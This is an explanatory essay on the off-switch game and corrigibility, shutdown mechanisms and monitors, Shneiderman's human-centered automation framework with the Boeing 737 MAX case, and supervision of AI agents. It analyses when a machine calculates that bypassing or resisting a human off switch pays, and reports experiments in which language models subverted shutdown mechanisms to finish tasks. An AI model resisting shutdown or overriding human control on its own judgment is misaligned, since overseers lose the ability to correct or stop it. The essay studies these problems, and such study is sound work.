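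Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this advantage $\Delta$ and show that, with a human who judges correctly, it equals the smaller of two quantities:

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

The first quantity, 18 here, is what the residents' approval adds compared with switching off. The second, 0.4 × 20 = 8, is the harm their veto prevents compared with acting at once.

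The machine waits because the residents' decision carries information about $U$, not because anything in this calculation obliges it to obey. If lightning controlled the switch and tripped it half the time, the outcome would carry no such information, and waiting would be worth only 5. Designers therefore have to model the person as a player whose choice depends on $U$, because the machine never gains by waiting if they model the person as a random part of the surroundings.

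### When people judge badly

Real residents make mistakes. Suppose they give the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the value of $U$. A wrong answer throws away the 18 points that good plans bring and lets through the bad ones, which cost 8. Waiting is then worth

$$18(1-e)-8e=18-26e$$

If the residents err 20 percent of the time, waiting is worth 12.8 points and the machine should still ask. If their error rate is above 8/26, or about 31 percent, it does better by acting without asking. Interruptions also take up the residents' time, and if each one sets them back more than 8 points, the machine does better by not asking even if they never err.

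In some cases most people would want the machine to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because there is little doubt about what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of when it should stop. However, the same calculation gives the machine a reason to overrule any adult whose judgment it rates poorly enough.

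A fixed error rate is probably too harsh on adults, who are less likely to go wrong when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a noisily rational person, who approves the plan with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)}$$

In this formula a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person, the reverse of the earlier formula for noisy choice. With $\beta=10$, residents approve a plan worth 10 about 73 percent of the time and one worth 40 about 98 percent of the time. Across the range from −40 to +60 they give the wrong answer in nearly 14 percent of cases, but waiting is still worth about 16.5. If the same number of errors were spread evenly across important and trivial cases, waiting would be worth about 14.4.

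When the machine's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better. A correction is any decision that overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and people's decisions follow the true value closely. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if corrections came at random.

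Later work relaxed the assumptions about people. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues show that for any belief and any pattern of irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that this analysis represents an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. They instead assume that the person is rational within cognitive limits, and they let the machine learn from the person's choices. They prove that when the person can err, the machine stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants. Systems that produce a single best estimate, such as standard neural networks, do not meet this condition.

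### A machine that has learned enough

After a few winters, the heating system might have enough data on the household to narrow $U$ to between 5 and 15. Acting at once is still worth 10 on average. Since every possible value is now positive, residents who judge correctly would always approve, so waiting is also worth 10. If there is any chance that they press the switch by mistake, acting without asking is worth more on average.

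Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*, the title of an undated article on the website Arbital. The machine defers as long as people have something to teach it, but its purpose is to learn. On this view, deference in Russell's program is a temporary result of the machine's ignorance, and it would be weakest in the machines that had studied people longest.

A machine with other sources of information could stop deferring sooner. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only evidence about $U$. Suppose the heating system could learn the exact value of $U$ from the residents' travel bookings. Deciding for itself would then be worth 18, as much as asking people who never err and more than asking people who sometimes do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a robot with other sources may prefer to learn from those and make the decision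 itself.

Defenders of the program can answer that a machine that is confident and right does no harm by going ahead, which is true of the heating plan if $U$ is at least 5. But people need an off switch mostly for machines that are confident and wrong, and those machines make the same calculation.

A better answer relies on Russell's requirement that the machine never give zero probability to any possible set of preferences. Suppose the heating system gives a 99 percent chance that $U$ lies between 5 and 15 and a 1 percent chance that it is −20. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so the machine still has a reason to wait, though an error rate of 2 percent is enough to cancel it. Now suppose the unlikely outcome is −1,000, perhaps because the boiler has a fault that could start a fire. Acting is then worth slightly less than zero, waiting for a perfect judge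 is still worth 9.9, and the machine should ask even if the residents are wrong almost half the time. When an action might be disastrous, the incentive to defer can therefore persist even after the machine has learned a great deal, as long as it still gives the disaster some probability.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a machine could know someone's preferences perfectly without knowing the value of an action. A heating system could have an exact model of how the residents weigh comfort against gas but not detect that an engineer has left the boiler in pieces. People who know something the machine doesn't can still prevent a bad decision. This reply is strong for household devices but weaker for a machine that observes far more than its owners do.

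Designers might try to preserve deference by making the machine less certain than its evidence justifies. This leaves people worse off when they make errors. Suppose $U$ lies between 5 and 15, but the designers force the system to act as if it could be anywhere from −40 to +60. If residents are wrong 20 percent of the time, the system expects 12.8 points from waiting, so it asks. The residents actually get 8 on average, when they could have had 10. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

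### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

The theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. In its game, a person knows whether a hidden number $\theta$ is 0 or 1, each equally likely, and tells the machine what to do. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The machine's formula has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error, which would make it calculate +54 instead of −50.

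The faulty machine is uncertain about $\theta$, as Russell's second principle requires. But with the wrong sign, it rates the risky action above the safe one whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, so nothing the person says about $\theta$ can change its choice. An off switch does not help, because the machine also rates continuing above shutting down. In 5 percent of cases, the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1. These cases lower the person's average score by 2.5 points, more than all the other cases together can add, so the person is better off without the machine whatever strategy they use.

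A wrong prior has the same effect. If the heating system has ruled out every value of $U$ below 5 and the true value is −20, the residents will be right to press the switch. But the system has to treat the press as a mistake, because it assigns zero probability to their being right.

The off-switch game's theorem still holds, because it assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct, but Carey questions how useful it is. People need a shutdown button in case their other precautions fail, and a mistake in the machine's beliefs is one such failure. To rely on the theorem, designers would need a machine that was uncertain about everything that might matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is far beyond any computer, and any shortcut could introduce another error.

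Russell acknowledges the difficulty of choosing a prior. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* recounts an example from *Human Compatible* in which a robot gets strong evidence that a person values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot can't learn this from any amount of evidence if it never considered the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, it can learn nothing more general than what she wanted at one minute on one day. Russell writes that there is "no working example" of a system that solves this, though he thinks the general idea fits within current machine learning.

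Carey credits Milli and colleagues with a partial remedy, in which the machine obeys for a trial period while it checks whether its model predicts the orders it receives. A machine with a sign error would predict them badly. Carey replies that this check deals with only some errors, and that the machine will resist correction whenever the check misses one.

### When each side knows something different

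In the original game, the residents know everything relevant that the heating system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Russell co-wrote the paper, so this criticism comes from inside the program.

They illustrate the problem with a person who wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code it has obtained suits the older version or the newer one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

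| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average is negative, so the person says no. On version 2.0 it is positive, so the person says yes. The expected result is +1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the person only when it has modern code. Running legacy code earns 3 in one case and loses 1 in another. When the assistant has modern code, the person stops it on version 1.0 and lets it run on version 2.0, which earns 5. The total over the four cases is 7, an average of +1.75. The best plan has the assistant bypass the switch half the time, even though both players want the same thing and the person reasons perfectly.

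Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human knows everything the machine knows, there is a best plan in which the machine always defers. They prove that there is a best plan in which it never defers if the machine knows everything the human knows. The machines people worry about most observe more than humans do, which puts them closer to the second case.

If the assistant can report everything it has seen, the human can safely make every decision. In the file game, this raises the expected result to +2, because the code then runs only in the two cases where it works. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant waits in every case when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but in only half of the cases when the human sees the whole number.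 The extra detail allows a better plan, which happens to involve less asking. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can have the same effect.

The loss of deference does not reduce value in these examples. The expected result rises from 1 to 4/3 in the three-version game, so anyone who trusts the payoffs should welcome the change. Garber and colleagues worry that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, and that a machine that avoids the switch to maximize it could then do harm. They do not know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Their game still assumes a rational human, a single round and free questions. Earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showed that the original result depends on the questions being free.

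### Stops that do not depend on the machine's beliefs

All of these results concern the machine's own tendency to accept being stopped. Another approach is to build a stop that works whatever the machine has concluded. Suppose that in Carey's game, the designers program the machine to shut down whenever it is told to. The person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown if the machine goes the wrong way. This earns 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. Carey, who calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button", argues that such a guarantee can rest on one small module that engineers have verified, whereas the tendency depends on all of the machine's beliefs.

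The expected result turns negative again if a faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the override applies, because the machine still calculates that shutting down is bad. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown does not reliably help. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly, and so achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the machine expects from continuing, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse or better off.

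Benavoli and colleagues propose a different change to the machine's values. The machine would rank outcomes first by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction and only then by how well the task goes. It would prefer obeying the instruction and leaving the house cold to disobeying it for a plan worth 60, or even 60 million. No ordinary utility scale can express this ranking, because a large enough gain on the task would outweigh the instruction. They prove that in their model the strict ranking allows a machine to be useful and still shut down when told to. They acknowledge that a machine would have difficulty learning this preference from people's choices.

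A written instruction does not create such a ranking in today's language models. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. System prompts normally take precedence, so this is the opposite of what a designer would want.

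Some developers are building shutdown mechanisms outside their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, describes safeguards from training to public release, including isolated environments and monitoring. For research, the company has a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop a job, or if the system itself goes down, and it does not need the model's agreement to do so. The 35 seconds begin with the decision, however, so a person or a monitor has to notice the problem first.

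Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a way to stop a model earlier. A classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into categories, checks for attempts to break out of a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protection can fail if the classifier misses an attempt.

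Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. In evaluations inside its sandbox tooling, which isolates a model from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various mistakes in how the sandboxes were set up, but this did not compromise systems outside the sandbox.

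Neither these findings nor the shutdown experiments test the off-switch theorem, because developers did not train these models by solving assistance games or design them to compare the value of acting with the value of letting a person decide. The shutdown experiments do show that developers cannot assume that models trained in other ways will let themselves be switched off.

An outside stop would work on Carey's machine with the sign error, where the theorem gives no protection. But a stop like OpenAI's begins only after something has looked wrong, while the machine in the off-switch game announces its plan and waits, so the residents can object before it burns any gas. Both arrangements also depend on how well people judge. Residents who misjudged the heating plan more than 31 percent of the time would do better, on average, with a system that ignored them.

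## How human-centered design keeps people in control of automation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out what a machine must believe before it will let people stop it. Shneiderman asks what a device must show people and let them do so that they can stop or redirect it, regardless of what it has calculated. His answer began as a criticism of a list that engineers had used for about four decades.

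### One scale or two

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation. Paraphrased, they are:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
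| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The heating system that announces its plan and starts only if the residents agree is at level 5. If it instead gave them ten minutes to object and then started, it would be at level 6. More automation on this scale means less human control by definition, because each step up takes something from the person, beginning with the choice among options and ending with any say at all.

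The idea of a single scale of automation spread widely. The Society of Automotive Engineers rates cars in a similar way, from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. Shneiderman repeated the single scale in his own textbook before he turned against it. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. That year, he, Parasuraman and Wickens divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital monitor might do the first two by itself and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Shneiderman accepts that the stages add detail, but he thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal.

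His own framework treats automation and human control as separate quantities and plots each product on a square, with automation increasing from left to right and human control from bottom to top.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle, baking | Phone camera, elevator |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, clock, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker, anti-lock brakes |

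A mousetrap does one simple thing, and nobody directs it once it is set. People play the piano to build a skill and enjoy using it, so a computer may help with lessons but should leave the playing to them. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could make a decision. Since the passenger can't correct a mistake, Shneiderman wants engineers to design it with extreme care, test it extensively and keep monitoring it once it is in wide use.

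Ben Shneiderman usually recommends combining high human control with high automation, as a phone camera does. The screen shows the picture the user would get. The user chooses the framing, the zoom and the moment, while the software sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the user can tap on the friend to correct the focus.

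Shneiderman recommends that corner for complex, poorly understood tasks whose conditions vary, not for every product. For predictable tasks, such as changing gear on a normal highway, he accepts automation with little human control. A task can move across the square as engineers standardize its setting, as they did with elevator shafts.

### Too much automation and too much control

The square has danger zones along its right and top edges. The zone on the right represents excessive automation. Shneiderman's examples include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, after which US investigators warned against adding automation "because we can". He also criticizes the name Autopilot because it encourages drivers to overestimate the system and so pay less attention.

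Excessive human control, at the top, lets people make deadly mistakes. For example, a car that starts for a drunk driver gives the driver more control than is safe. Shneiderman regards such "human mistakes" as design failures, and his remedy is the *interlock*, a built-in guard that blocks a dangerous action no matter who requests it. Some cars have a breath-test interlock that prevents the driver from starting the engine after drinking too much alcohol. On railroads, Positive Train Control prevents train drivers from taking curves too fast.

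The boundaries of the danger zones are not obvious. Xu defines over-automation as high automation with low human control, and over-control as the reverse. Those definitions cover two quarters of the square, including the airbag and the piano, which Shneiderman thinks are fine where they are. Shneiderman draws the zones as narrow strips at the edges but gives no rule for how wide they should be.

### The tools of control

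Shneiderman offers six design rules for getting a product into the upper right corner, which he calls the Prometheus Principles. An elevator follows nearly all of them. The panel is *consistent* from one building to the next, so people know how to choose a floor. A *continuous display* shows which floor the car is on. A button lights up when pressed, which is *feedback* that the system has registered the request. The changing floor number is a *progress indicator*, and a tone and the opening door *report completion*.

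The remaining rule is that actions should be *rapid, incremental and reversible*. If each step is small and easy to undo, people can learn what a control does by trying it, and they can correct mistakes quickly. For example, a photographer who makes a picture too bright can move the slider back. A system that made twenty edits at once, with no way to undo them one by one, would do the same work but give the photographer much less control.

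These rules help people do what they intend, but some intended actions are dangerous, and interlocks are designed to block them. On a jet, the thrust reversers, which slow the plane after landing, engage only when a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600 degrees Fahrenheit (about 315 degrees Celsius). The software equivalent is range checking, in which a program rejects inputs or results outside permitted limits. In hospitals, the same principle stops a patient-controlled pain pump from giving doses too close together.

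An *override* lets a person set the automation aside, which is the opposite of what an interlock does. Firefighters and furniture movers, for example, can take over an elevator. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) describes a hard case in which the two tools conflict. A car that could not go more than 20 miles per hour above the speed limit would save many lives, but it would also slow down a parent rushing an injured child to the hospital. He does not resolve the conflict. Designers who add an emergency override have to accept that people will also use it in other situations.

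The last tool is the *activity log*, or audit trail, modeled on the flight data recorder. A log lets people find the cause of a failure, fix the design and sometimes reverse the harm, though it cannot prevent the first failure. When trading algorithms caused billions of dollars in losses within minutes, market managers with adequate records could often repair the damage. A broadly sympathetic review of Shneiderman's book for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (2022) notes how often he returns to audit trails and to control centers, rooms from which staff can see what many automated devices are doing and why. It also notes that the book repeats many points that human factors specialists had been making for 40 years, starting in aviation.

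### Four ways to divide control

Designers also have to decide which parts of a task a person should control, and when. Shneiderman describes four types of control.

The first is the *degree* of control, which he sets separately for each task. Driving, for instance, consists of dozens of tasks. He would automate parking heavily and let the driver choose a speed for cruise control to hold. Choosing the route would be mostly up to people, with the computer suggesting options. When an emergency vehicle appears, he wants the driver in full control, because a police officer may give directions by hand or voice. A single level of automation for the whole car would hide these differences.

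In *shared* control, the person and the computer control different features at the same time, as with the phone camera. Navigation apps work this way too. The traveler enters a destination and departure time, the software proposes routes based on traffic, and the traveler picks the shorter or more scenic one.

*Time frames* of control separate decisions by how quickly somebody has to make them. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves and point their own antennas and solar panels. Controllers on the ground choose where the rovers should explore, deal with equipment failures and take advantage of unexpected opportunities. Aviation has at least four time frames:

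- Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond.
- Pilots fly the plane minute by minute.
- Ground controllers and airline managers decide on speed, altitude and changes of flight plan hour by hour.
- Airline managers plan maintenance week by week, using recorded data on how the engines have performed.

A plane can be almost fully automatic over a millisecond and mostly under human control over an hour. Rating the whole plane at a single level of automation would hide this difference.

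The fourth type is the *evolution* of control. Early automatic transmissions worked badly and took decades of refinement to generally outperform drivers who changed gear by hand. Even now, drivers can take over on steep hills or icy roads. Shneiderman advises handing over control as a machine proves reliable, and training people for each change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman's most serious example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner involved in two crashes within five months that killed all 346 people on board. Official investigations support much of his criticism but also show that the designers relied heavily on human control.

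The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked. MCAS operated when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the reading from an angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

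Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. In about the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered it repeatedly but did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one, and the plane crashed about six minutes after takeoff.

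Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, accuses Boeing of concealing MCAS from them. Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS. An alert meant to tell crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on the vast majority of MAX planes, and Boeing kept delivering those planes after it learned of the problem.

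Pilots did have an override, a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabilizer, and an existing emergency procedure covered when to use them. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot, traveling in the spare cockpit seat, recognized what was happening and told them to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings afterward but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

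The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches too, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabilizer was already out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the nose up. The data also suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

NTSB found that Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate wrongly, whereas Shneiderman says the designers believed their system could not fail. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct the problem. It tested this assumption by moving the stabilizer in a simulator with its test pilots, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading or the other warnings that reading would set off. On the real flights, the control column shook to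 warn of a stall while alerts reported conflicting speeds and altitudes. NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of so many warnings at once. NTSB stressed that it was not analyzing the pilots' actions, which were a matter for the accident investigations.

Boeing had some evidence that its assumption was risky. The committee reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds.

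Shneiderman's methods would have changed this design. A display could have shown that MCAS was moving the stabilizer and which sensor reading had triggered it. The manual and training would have covered MCAS. A software guard could have compared the two sensors and blocked MCAS when their readings were far apart. When pilots reversed the stabilizer movement, MCAS could have stayed off until they turned it on again.

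But engineers did not need a two-dimensional framework to think of these measures. Boeing's own guidelines already said that MCAS should not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane", and the committee found that it did. The staff blame commercial pressure, concealment and weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration, as well as faulty engineering. A designer using Shneiderman's square could also have placed MCAS next to anti-lock brakes, as a fast automatic aid that needs little human control. The case is therefore better evidence for the individual methods, and for the independent oversight Shneiderman also recommends, than for the square.

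### What counts as control

Shneiderman concedes that the framework lacks objective measures of control and autonomy, and he calls developing them an important direction for research. Without such measures, two designers can place the same product in different corners of the framework, and neither can show that the other is wrong. In another 2020 article, he expected later researchers to challenge and refine his ideas and to test them with quantitative and qualitative studies.

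Shneiderman's claim that human control and automation can both be high depends on defining control as how reliably people get the result they want. A photographer with an automatic camera has more control in this sense, because few people could set the aperture, focus and color balance by hand before the moment had passed. If control instead means how many of the decisions a person makes, Sheridan and Verplank were right that automation reduces it, since the photographer makes one fewer decision each time the camera sets the focus.

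The two views are compatible if one applies to single decisions and the other to whole activities. Automating more of a single decision usually leaves the person with less to decide, but handing over the small decisions in an activity can leave people freer to make the important ones. The four types of control are a way of choosing which decisions to hand over.

People can get better results with automation without gaining more control. Andrada points out in *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that people who do more with a computer may have outsourced an ability and lost some of their flexibility of action. A traveler who always reaches the right address with a navigation app may be unable to choose another road when the app fails. A useful measure would have to cover both what people achieve when the automation works and what they can still do when it goes wrong.

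### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operators get a dull job that people do badly, interrupted by emergencies they have had little practice handling.

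Making the machine more reliable can make this worse. Suppose an automated system needs a person to step in once every 10,000 hours. An operator who watches it for 1,500 hours a year will face a failure about once every seven years. The rest of the time, paying close attention makes no visible difference.

Shneiderman cites Bainbridge against designers who aim for full autonomy, but her argument also applies to the designs he prefers, in which a person supervises a highly automated system. He acknowledges this, writing that people struggle to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, and that their skills may fade before they need them.

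One of his replies is to use AI to keep operators alert, for example by warning drivers or medical staff when their attention slips and giving them immediate feedback on their performance. This may help with boredom, but it could backfire in an emergency. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed people's mental resources and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. It asked for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most. Feedback therefore has to be selective, which makes it harder to design than a light that confirms each button press.

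Interlocks are a stronger reply because they work when nobody is paying attention. The thrust reversers stay locked in flight even if both pilots are exhausted. But engineers can build interlocks only against dangers they foresee, and people supervise complex systems largely to handle unforeseen ones.

Shneiderman also suggests moving supervision away from individual users. Regional centers might eventually manage the traffic flow of thousands of cars, track near misses and change speeds to suit the weather, much as air traffic controllers do. Their staff would see unusual events often enough to stay in practice, but could not take over the steering of any one car in time.

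### Machines that act faster than people

Some systems, such as airbags, act too quickly for people to supervise them while they operate. For these, Shneiderman proposes that people exercise control over a longer time frame. They decide in advance how the airbag should behave, test it, and study crash records to improve the next version.

This is a reasonable answer, but it shifts control from the passenger to the engineers and regulators who decide how the airbag works. The passenger decides nothing once the car is moving. A promise to keep "people" in control is therefore vague unless it is clear which people will have that control.

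It also matters whether people act before the harm or after it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that writers on AI often confuse control with oversight, and they reserve "control" for what people do beforehand or in real time. By that definition, reading a log after an accident is not control, even though it may prevent the next accident. Shneiderman's list of methods mixes control with review after the fact. A display and an override let people change what is happening now, whereas an activity log helps only with future events unless the damage can be reversed, as it often can after a bad trade but not after a plane crash.

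### Supervising AI agents

The same problems now arise with AI agents, in the narrower sense of programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as changing a company's software or booking a trip. With older machines, only people started an action. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, notes that AI systems can also start one, based on what they infer about the user's behavior and intentions. These systems are also harder to predict, which weakens human control. Xu concedes that current AI is not an effective collaborator.

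Designers can leave the final decision to the user at several points. In *shared planning*, the agent drafts a list of steps and the user edits it before work begins. This gives the user control over the longest time frame, but a plan can't cover what the agent discovers along the way. For individual steps, the agent can send an *approval request* and wait for an answer, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. A user who tells the agent to approve its own steps moves it to level 7 if it still reports each one, or to level 8 if the user has to check.

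Cohoon (2026) connects the tools for controlling agents to much older design advice. Settings such as sliders let users limit an agent before it acts. Once the agent is running, a stop button serves the same purpose as the "clearly marked exits" that Molich and Nielsen recommended in 1990. A chatbot can let users return to an earlier point in the conversation and take it in another direction. For code, version control lets users restore an earlier version of a program if the agent breaks something.

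These tools apply Shneiderman's rule about reversible actions, and they suggest when it is worth interrupting the user for approval. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and a user needs 15 seconds to check each one. Approving every step would take 50 minutes. If only eight steps are hard to undo, such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting a file with no backup, the user could check those in two minutes and rely on undo for the rest. This works only if the agent, or the software around it, correctly identifies which steps are hard to undo.

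Users may approve requests without reading them, which is Bainbridge's problem in a new setting. Approval rates are a poor way to detect this because careful and careless users can have nearly the same rate. If one of the 200 steps is harmful, a careful user will reject it and approve the other 99.5 percent, while a careless user who clicks "yes" every time will approve 100 percent.

Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. If a user often stops an agent, the user may be attentive, or the agent may perform badly. A user who has turned off approval requests may have given up supervising, or may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Watching can be sensible when a task is easy to undo, but it requires sustained attention, and an agent can take many steps before a person notices a mistake.

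In a better test, researchers would plant a few harmful steps in an agent's work, then record how many of them users catch, how long users take to catch them, and how much time they spend supervising. Researchers could run the test with approval requests at every step, with requests only before irreversible steps, and with no requests but a good display and a stop button. The results would help them develop the measure of control that Shneiderman's framework still lacks.

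## Whether AI meant to augment people helps them do better

Human-centered AI is meant to improve people's work as well as keep them in control. Xu writes that people and AI can together achieve gains that neither could reach alone, and Shneiderman wants computers to help people work in "masterful or extraordinary ways". Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. The results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers made different comparisons.

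### Three tests

The easiest test for an AI tool to pass is whether people do better with it than without it. A harder test is whether the person and the AI together do better than whichever is better alone. If they do, the pair shows *complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy. A third test compares the person's unaided skill after the AI is taken away with what it would have been if they had never used it.

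*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments that show the difference between the first two tests. Participants used the same kind of interface to detect fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds.

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
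| Pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did better with the AI on both tasks, by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. But only the bird task showed complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either did alone. If accuracy were all that mattered, a travel website would do better to let the AI check the reviews by itself.

For the third test, suppose people check reviews with the AI for a year and then lose access to it. Without the AI, they would have stayed at 55 percent correct. If they now get 50 percent right, their skill has dropped by five points, even though their work was better all year. If they get 60 percent right, they have learned something from using it.

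People using the AI on the hotel reviews scored lower than the AI alone because they had to choose between its answer and their own, and often chose wrongly. If the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on about 48 percent of the reviews. To equal the AI's overall score, the person has to choose the right answer in 69 percent of those cases. The actual score implies that people did so in about 60 percent. With the birds, they had to choose correctly in 61 percent of such cases to equal their own unaided score, and they managed about 86 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it.

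### What the meta-analyses found

The hotel and bird experiments were among 106 that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in their 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They collected 370 *effect sizes* from 74 papers. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

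People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. Compared with the better of the two, the pair did worse by 0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options and better by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero, though it did differ significantly from the loss on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave routine detail to the AI.

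Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference. Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI by 0.46 when the person was better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

These findings are awkward for HCAI because in more than 95 percent of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Xu's framework also gives people final authority. Explanations and confidence ratings, two popular ways to help people judge an AI's advice, had no significant effect on either comparison.

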